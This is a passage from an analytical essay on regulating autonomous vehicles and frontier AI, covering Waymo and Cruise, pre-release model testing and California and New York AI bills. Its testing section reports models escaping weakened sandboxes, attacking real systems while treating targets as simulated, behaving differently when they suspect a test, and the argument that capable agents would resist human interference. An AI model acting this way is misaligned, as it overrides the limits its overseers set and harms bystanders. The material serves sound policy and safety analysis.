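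Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide better evidence. Waymo says its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. This is Waymo's own analysis, and Loupia cautions that the result depends on the method (*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). But an independent study of about 50 million miles also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

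There is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but most of it exists only because regulators let the cars carry passengers without it. If regulators had required this much evidence first, the cars would have stayed off the road indefinitely.

### California's permits

California issues permits for driverless vehicles in three stages. Companies first test with a safety driver in the vehicle, then test without one, and then apply to deploy, which includes carrying paying passengers. Rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each of the first two stages for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to a California Assembly paper, 36 companies had a permit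 to test with a driver, but only six had a permit to test without one.

Skipping a stage is unlawful. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person sat at the wheel. California's DMV cancelled the registrations of all 16 cars within about a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

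Fifty thousand miles is a very low requirement. At the injury-crash rate Waymo uses for human drivers, an average person would cover that distance without such a crash about four times in five. A system ten times as dangerous would still do so about one time in seven. The test will stop some terrible systems, but it can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one, and it gives almost no information about deaths.

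The DMV therefore relies more on the rest of the application. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must describe its safety case and the evidence for it, and show that it can pay for injuries. It must also specify the roads and conditions in which the cars will operate, and design the cars so that they can't drive themselves outside those limits. To add a type of road, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, the company needs further approval and usually another 25,000 miles of tests.

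The company has to satisfy the DMV that its cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk", rather than that they are "safe to operate", as the previous rules required. The new wording is more accurate, since no car is completely safe, but the phrase alone leaves unclear how much risk is too much. Officials have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a company can't be sure in advance what they will decide.

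### Cruise loses its permits

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next day Cruise's representatives met DMV officials and showed them a video. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. Cruise said at the time that it had shown the whole video. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, according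 to the department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

One of the order's two reasons was that the cars were not safe for the public, because they might respond just as badly the next time someone was underneath one. Strictly, this reason concerns future risk, and the woman's injuries were evidence of that risk, much as casualties are often the best evidence that an attack was unlawful. The fault existed before the crash, but the DMV would probably not have discovered it if nobody had been hit.

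The other reason was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Such misrepresentation matters more when a regulator grants permission in stages than when it demands full proof at the start. The DMV had let Cruise deploy without conclusive evidence on the understanding that the DMV would monitor the results and step in if necessary, which it can't do if the company hides its failures.

The criminal case was also about honesty, and nobody charged Cruise with a crime for putting the car on the road. Cruise had sent the federal road safety agency a written report that left out the dragging. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company admitted giving the agency a false record to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The government can still prosecute if Cruise breaks the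 terms of the agreement within three years.

### Waymo leaves the freeways

The DMV did not need an injury to act against Waymo. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and its cars had not hit anything.

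On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from driving or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman who called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrections, but these evidently had not solved the problem. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed it. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped its freeway rides in every other market too.

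The DMV withdrew part of Waymo's permission because the company had repeatedly failed in a specific way that could easily have killed a road worker. It did not need to find that Waymo had been careless, and it imposed no punishment. Evidence of this kind of failure would make Cedar's release reckless if Cedar had it beforehand.

Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure is an average, and most of the miles behind it probably come from city streets, because Waymo opened its freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. A car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still be much worse at recognising a row of traffic cones. The freeway ban could nevertheless lead to more deaths if Waymo is safer than human drivers on freeways in general, because some of its passengers will now make those trips with human drivers. The DMV limited this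 risk by using its power to restrict a permit by type of road, which let the cars keep running on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest.

### Britain's offence of hiding the danger

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a clearer safety standard than California does. The government must set principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Ministers planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

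Section 24 makes it an offence for a company responsible for authorised vehicles to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information it should have provided, even if nobody is hurt. If someone dies or is seriously injured in an incident connected with the false or missing information, section 25 creates an aggravated offence with a much heavier maximum sentence. Duff likewise recommended punishing careless drivers whether or not they happen to cause harm.

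An offence like this would give Ash a reason to disclose its estimate of a 1 percent chance of disaster, because hiding it from the regulator would be a crime. Unless the regulator insists on seeing test results, the Act is less useful against a firm like Birch, which never ran the tests and so has no results to hide. Cedar would not commit the offence, since it could truthfully report that it didn't know.

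### Permission after proof and permission in stages

Drug makers also work in stages, usually giving a new drug to a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then thousands. But the people in those trials agree to take part, doctors monitor them, and the public has to wait for the results. California's stages put people at risk who never volunteered, such as the pedestrian whom Cruise's car dragged. Hansson would allow this if it were part of a fair exchange that also benefits the people exposed to the risk. If Waymo's figures are right, pedestrians benefit, but nobody could have promised them that when the first cars went out.

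Releasing a system in stages works well when failures are small and show up quickly. The DMV acted six days after the cars entered the construction zone. Thalidomide's damage appeared only when babies were born, and doctors took several more years to connect it with the drug. Richardson-Merrell distributed thalidomide to about 20,000 American patients while its application was pending, calling this an investigation, but the gradual release didn't protect the children of women who took the drug early in pregnancy.

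A regulator must also be able to revoke a licence. The DMV could order Waymo's cars off the freeways, but a regulator could not recall an AI model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Proposals to license AI models would therefore need to require more proof before a downloadable model is first released than California requires for a car.

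## What testing can show about a frontier AI model before release

A regulator that licensed AI models would have to rely heavily on the developer's own tests, since nobody else runs as many. A recent release by the American company Anthropic shows how much such tests can establish. On 9 November 2026 it released two versions of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. The versions are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

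### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic described its tests in a "system card", a document that AI developers often publish with a new model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through it section by section. Anthropic checked, among other things, whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, whether attackers could hijack it with hidden instructions, and how it behaved when a task was impossible. It also studied the model's behaviour in pilot use. Outside groups, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also ran tests.

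In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model is below the company's threshold for helping to develop new kinds of weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what score would have changed the decision.

Other tests check whether a model misbehaves when no one has asked it to. AI agents often work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent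 of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The earlier Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent, and Opus 5.5, a model from September, in 3.3 percent.

The drop from 39 percent to 3.1 percent is large enough to suggest a real improvement over Mythos 5. But Anthropic built the scenarios to be tempting, so 3.1 percent is not an estimate of how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use. The true rate could be much lower, since most tasks offer no such temptation, or higher in situations that nobody thought to test. The model sometimes left its sandbox during the tests, so the result doesn't verify that it will stay there after release.

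### From the results to "low" risk

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour as low. It bases this rating on an argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), not on any single test. The company published the report in August and updates it when it releases a new model. The argument separately addresses three kinds of "misalignment", a model's tendency to act in ways its developer did not intend.

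| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgment of the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The last column rests largely on the assumption that a misaligned model would misbehave many times, so monitoring would catch at least one attempt early enough. If monitoring has a 30 percent chance of catching any one attempt, it would miss all of ten independent attempts less than 3 percent of the time, but it would miss a single attempt 70 percent of the time. The argument is therefore good for a model that misbehaves often and reversibly, but much weaker for a rare failure that does its damage the first time, as South's did.

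The rest of the argument depends heavily on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If that is true, the fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any, but otherwise it is weak evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives some evidence against the claim. It ranks the model among the most capable the company had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and calls this weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

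The rating has also changed in response to accidents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's summer 2025 models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised the rating to low in August 2026 because Claude models had got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. In each, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

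METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but it redacted nothing. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

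Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the low rating for misalignment in Mythos 5.2, but calls such assessments ultimately "a function of vibes". This is a little harsh, because Anthropic's argument has separate premises that a critic can dispute. But the argument provides no way to convert 3.1 percent, or any other test result, into a probability of catastrophe.

### When a model suspects a test

The rule of three is unreliable for a model with "evaluation awareness", the ability to recognise a test, because such a model may behave differently in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

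A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic has a stricter measure that counts transcripts where the model seems to treat the situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. The measure uses interpretability tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside a neural network. Mythos 5.2 scored 43 percent on it, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

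Some algebra shows why the difference between 43 and 96 percent matters. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *a* of trials and fails in a share *f* of all trials. Its failure rate when it suspects nothing is then at most

*f* / (1 − *a*)

It reaches that maximum if it never fails while suspicious. With *f* at 3.1 percent and *a* at 43 percent, the maximum is 5.4 percent, which is not much worse than the published figure. With *a* at 96 percent, the maximum is about 78 percent, so the test would say almost nothing about an unsuspecting model. (This is only an illustration, because the awareness figures come from different tests from the sandbox figure.)

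The true rate depends on how much suspicion changes behaviour. The main complaint in cheema's essay is that the system card gives little or no indication of this, not even whether suspicion makes the model behave better or worse. Researchers can at least try to measure the effect. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of suspicion during testing in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

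A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

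Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think the people involved weren't real. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones during a test could make the same mistake after release.

### Unsafe or uninformative

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argue that for some future systems better tests will not solve this problem. Their article "Regulating advanced artificial agents", published in *Science* in 2024, is about "long-term planning agents", systems designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. The argument can be set out in five steps:

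1. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind has a reason to stop people from interfering with it, because interference could prevent it from reaching its goal.
2. A test shows whether the agent would act on that reason only if the agent believes it has a real opportunity.
3. The agent is capable enough to distinguish a real opportunity from a staged one.
4. Testers must therefore either give it a real opportunity, which is unsafe, or stage one, in which case good behaviour is uninformative.
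5. Nobody should build a system that could escape human control without good evidence that it won't.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build such agents.

The first step is most plausible for their main example, a system trained to maximise a reward that people can withhold. It is less clear that it applies to today's models, which also learn by imitating human writing. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. But current models can carry out long plans. Anthropic reports that its 5.2 model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The AISI incident also shows that a model can attack bystanders to complete a narrow task, without any long-term ambition.

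The third step is too strong for present models, since Mythos 5 was wrong about who was real. A model that makes such mistakes may misbehave in a staged test, and testers can learn from that. This becomes less reassuring as models improve. An agent also doesn't need to recognise every test if it behaves well whenever it has doubts.

The AISI incident comes close to the dilemma in the fourth step. The real internet connection helped make the test informative, but it also allowed the test to affect real people. AISI no longer enables internet access by default, which makes its tests safer but may make them less realistic. As a middle option, testers can give a model a real opportunity to do something mildly harmful, such as reading a private file, but good behaviour there may not predict what it would do when more was at stake.

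Testers can also examine a model's internals and training data. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only converse with it failed. However, the teams had good reason to think that something was wrong with the model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI" (2025) that interpretability tools add a useful layer of evidence but cannot reliably rule out deception. Bengio and colleagues said much the same about ordinary tests.

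The argument of Cohen and colleagues doesn't yet show that a model like Mythos 5.2 is untestable, but evidence for their view is growing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

If Cohen and colleagues are right about future agents, a rule that takes effect at deployment would apply too late. Alexander and colleagues place blame at a point that, for most products, is the release. A developer whose agent might escape during a test could reach that point in the laboratory.

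### Safety cases and proofs

Anthropic's risk report is close to a safety case, the structured argument that Bengio and colleagues want developers to submit. In "Safety Cases" (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues write that a developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. The developer could also rely on the advice of other AI systems that have already proved trustworthy. Anthropic's argument about new biological weapons is mainly that the model isn't capable enough, while its argument about misalignment combines trust and safeguards. Inability is probably the easiest of these to test, but a developer can't keep relying on it as models improve.

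In "A sketch of an AI control safety case" (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety argument based on safeguards for a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company. A "red team" of testers has the model try to steal data in a test setting, and the developer uses the results to estimate the chance that a real attempt would succeed. The argument doesn't rely on trusting the model to behave well, but it requires the red team to bring out the model's full ability and the safeguards to work at least as well in real use as in the test.

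A safety case can count as verification when its evidence is strong enough for the stakes, and somebody has to judge whether it is. Britain's Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, before one of the planes caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An AI developer that has released many models without a catastrophe could easily make the same mistake.

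David Dalrymple and colleagues set a much higher standard in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024). They want a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system meets the specification under that model. The proof could set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. To verify South's system this way, even after a million clean trials, someone would still have to model the hospital network, define what counts as endangering a patient, and prove that the system would almost never do it.

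Andrew Dickson argues in "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024) that formal proofs apply to models of the world rather than the world itself, and that good enough models are out of reach for most of the threats people worry about. Formal proofs can be misleading even for ordinary software. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified computer systems, caused by wrong assumptions about what surrounded the verified parts.

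Dalrymple and colleagues don't think the model of the world has to be complete. It can allow for uncertainty, and if events don't match it, a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system. This could work well for a narrow job, such as controlling an insulin pump. It is hard to see how it would work for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody could specify every acceptable effect of its conversations with millions of people.

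Recent progress in AI mathematics should make the proofs much less work to write. It helps less with the specification, because nobody has defined harm to a patient as precisely as mathematicians had defined the terms in Fermat's Last Theorem. A developer might do better to prove properties of the sandbox, which is ordinary software, and make a safety case for the model inside it.

### What a developer could be blamed for ignoring

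At release, Anthropic could know how Mythos 5.2 compared with earlier models and what kinds of mistakes it made in the situations testers had tried. That knowledge is a reasonable basis for many everyday uses, but no one can verify with present methods that the model will not cause a catastrophe. AISI acknowledges that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that such systems will always behave as intended.

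Anthropic's position therefore resembles Cedar's, since it ran extensive tests but has no numerical estimate of the worst risk. But Anthropic also knows of specific faults in its models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed the summer's incidents on poor operational security and on two model faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards, so it could hardly call another accident of the same kind unforeseeable.

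A firm could also fairly be blamed for leaving out a simple precaution against a fault it knew about. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, could reduce how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent. A firm that knew this and didn't take such measures would be careless even if its tests before release had been excellent.

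Evaluation awareness is another known problem. Anthropic listed the possibility that it was more common than the company believed among the limitations of the August report. A developer that knows this shouldn't treat good behaviour in a test as though the model had suspected nothing. If it could measure the effect of suspicion but chose not to, it would be in the same position as Birch, which skipped its tests. (Anthropic may have measured the effect for Mythos 5.2 without publishing the result.)

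If no available test could have found the exact sequence of requests that brought down South's hospitals, it would be unfair to blame a developer for failing to predict it. But the developer knows such sequences may exist, and it chooses how widely to release the model and whether to keep the ability to withdraw it. Anthropic can restrict or withdraw Mythos 5.2 if monitoring reveals something worse than the tests did.

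## Penalties before harm in state and European AI laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made it illegal to release some AI models even if nobody was hurt. One critic, a leading developer, wanted the law to focus on disasters that had actually happened. The governor vetoed the bill, and the state laws that followed deal mostly with what developers publish.

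### What SB 1047 would have forbidden

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) barred developers from releasing a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would have been a crime involving at least gross negligence.

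The ban also applied to a developer's own use of the model for anything beyond training, testing or complying with the law, so a firm could not have avoided it by using a dangerous model only in-house.

Some of SB 1047's duties began earlier. Before training a model, a developer needed a way to shut it down and a written safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Each year a senior officer had to sign a statement assessing, among other things, the risk that the protocol would not be enough. The first statement was due up to 30 days after release and nobody had to approve it, so the bill did not create a licence.

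Birch would have broken the duty to assess its model by skipping its tests, while Cedar would have met that duty. The ban on release would have been hard to enforce against Cedar, because the state's attorney general would have had to persuade a court that an unmeasured risk was unreasonable. The court could also have compared Cedar's protocol with those of firms with similarly powerful models to judge whether Cedar had taken reasonable care. If none of those firms had an estimate of the risk either, that would have helped Cedar.

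### Anthropic's case for deterrence

Anthropic (2024) described an earlier, harsher version of the bill in a letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July. That version would have let the state sue for large penalties before any harm occurred if a developer's protocol fell short of certain standards, such as including enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have helped define the standards.

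Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with no experience building frontier models might easily require the wrong things.

Anthropic asked legislators to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Each developer would publish a protocol, but the state would not dictate its contents. If shortcomings in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop's maker can't realistically stop a terrorist from using the laptop to plan an attack, but a developer can in principle train a model not to help.

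Anthropic would have kept enforcement before harm only for firms that failed to publish or follow a protocol, firms that lied about one, and cases of imminent catastrophic risk.

The worry about requiring the wrong precautions is serious. The M85 had seemed to meet Norway's 1 percent limit on duds, and a state that wrote AI tests into law in 2024 might have been misled in the same way.

But Anthropic's alternative depends on the threat of having to pay for harm afterwards, which is weakest for the largest disasters because no firm could pay for them. The company said its approach should appeal to sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril", but most of that peril would fall on other people. Courts would also face the problem Anthropic raised about regulators, because a judge would struggle to say that a protocol fell short of best practices if nobody knows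 what those are. Strict liability would avoid that problem, but Anthropic proposed something closer to negligence, under which Cedar might well have escaped liability even after a catastrophe.

### The amendments

Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's suggestions in August. They dropped the planned agency but gave some of its powers to an existing one, and they greatly narrowed the penalties available before harm occurs.

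In the final text, the main penalty applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. The attorney general could ask a court to stop other violations but could not collect this penalty for them.

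The amended bill imposed a duty at deployment but mostly reserved the penalty for cases where harm occurred. If North's release had carried an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, but no such harm had followed, North would have broken the law and a court could have ordered it to withdraw the model. It would have owed the penalty only if the attorney general could show that the danger had been imminent.

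In a second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could go to court before any harm occurred. It also thought that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years (August 2026 to August 2027), once best practices were better established.

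### The veto and the replies

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones that could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting.

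The point about settings works well for accidents like South's, which depend on where people use the model. It is weaker for weapons of mass destruction, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon could ask for it in an ordinary chat window, without the model running in a hospital or a power station.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that Newsom had criticised it both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he also said that voluntary commitments from the industry "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had supported the bill because he wanted legislation "with real teeth". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety.

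Supporters also had evidence from inside the industry. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee opened its analysis of the bill with a letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned about AI companies' "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Anthropic had written that private companies did not have adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. If that is right, someone has to supply the incentive, and the dispute is over whether to do so before or after harm occurs.

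SB 1047 would have let developers keep experimenting, since they could write their own protocols. Its weakness was the phrase "unreasonable risk", because developers would have had to guess what a court would later decide it meant. Companies already operate under negligence law, which is just as vague, but they usually find out that they misjudged it only after an accident. Under SB 1047, a company that misjudged the standard could have lost a product that had hurt nobody.

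### New York passes a ban and then removes it

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

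The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike California's amended bill, the New York text did not require an injury or an imminent threat. North could therefore have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for an unreasonably dangerous release that caused no harm, and the attorney general would not have had to prove that North knew about the danger.

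This rule was triggered by deployment and carried a penalty, but the state still had the burden of proof. Releasing a model without being able to show that it was safe would not by itself have broken the ban. The attorney general could have argued that releasing such a powerful model without good evidence was an unreasonable risk, but nobody knows whether a judge would have agreed.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but only after agreeing with legislators to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she said in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

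The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed and replaced the whole article. It removed the ban on deployments that create an unreasonable risk and the duty to have appropriate safeguards in place before deploying. It also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The original text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so the ban seems to have been in force in New York for about a week.

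Hochul's concern about specificity was reasonable. Legislators could have kept the vague "unreasonable risk" standard or replaced it with a list of tests that a model must pass, but no existing test can rule out a catastrophe. They chose instead to require disclosure, which they could define precisely.

In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it may deploy a frontier model. This requirement resembles a licence, since deploying without a current statement is unlawful whether or not anyone gets hurt. But the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so a firm that files one can deploy a model however dangerous it is. A firm that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

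### What California penalises now

Newsom signed a replacement for SB 1047 exactly a year after vetoing it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of the kind he had criticised in 2024, but it omits SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases. This suggests the size threshold was not his decisive objection to the earlier bill.

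Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Each must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

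According to Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does any of four things:

- fails to publish or transmit a required document
- makes a statement that the law forbids
- fails to report an incident
- breaks its own framework

None of these requires an injury, except for some of the incidents that developers must report. A developer can therefore owe a penalty for a missing report or a broken promise even if the release caused no harm.

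This is very close to what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill. California limited enforcement before harm largely to making developers publish a plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. But it did not add the tougher liability after a catastrophe that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, so victims have to rely on existing tort law.

The penalty for breaking a framework could in principle apply to deploying an unverifiable system. If a developer promised to release a model only after making a convincing safety case, releasing one without it would be a violation. A developer that promised less would not be in violation, so the rule discourages ambitious promises. A developer can also relax its framework before a release, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. But the frameworks are public, so a company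 that lowers its standards just before a launch will have to explain itself to customers and journalists.

A million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that the penalty covers. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. Justice Frankfurter worried that drug companies might treat fines as a licence fee, and the same worry applies here. The publicity from a lawsuit by the state would probably hurt a developer more than the penalty.

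### Incidents that nobody has to report

SB 1047 would have made developers report a model that did something no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Loss of control over a model, for example, counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

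One category of reportable incident requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests probably don't qualify, because nobody was physically hurt and the models were not trying to deceive Anthropic. Anthropic published those cases anyway, but a less open company could have kept similar ones private.

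This is a serious gap in a law whose main purpose is to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by a group that Scott Singer led, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to help by generating evidence for later laws. It relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies some power to check.

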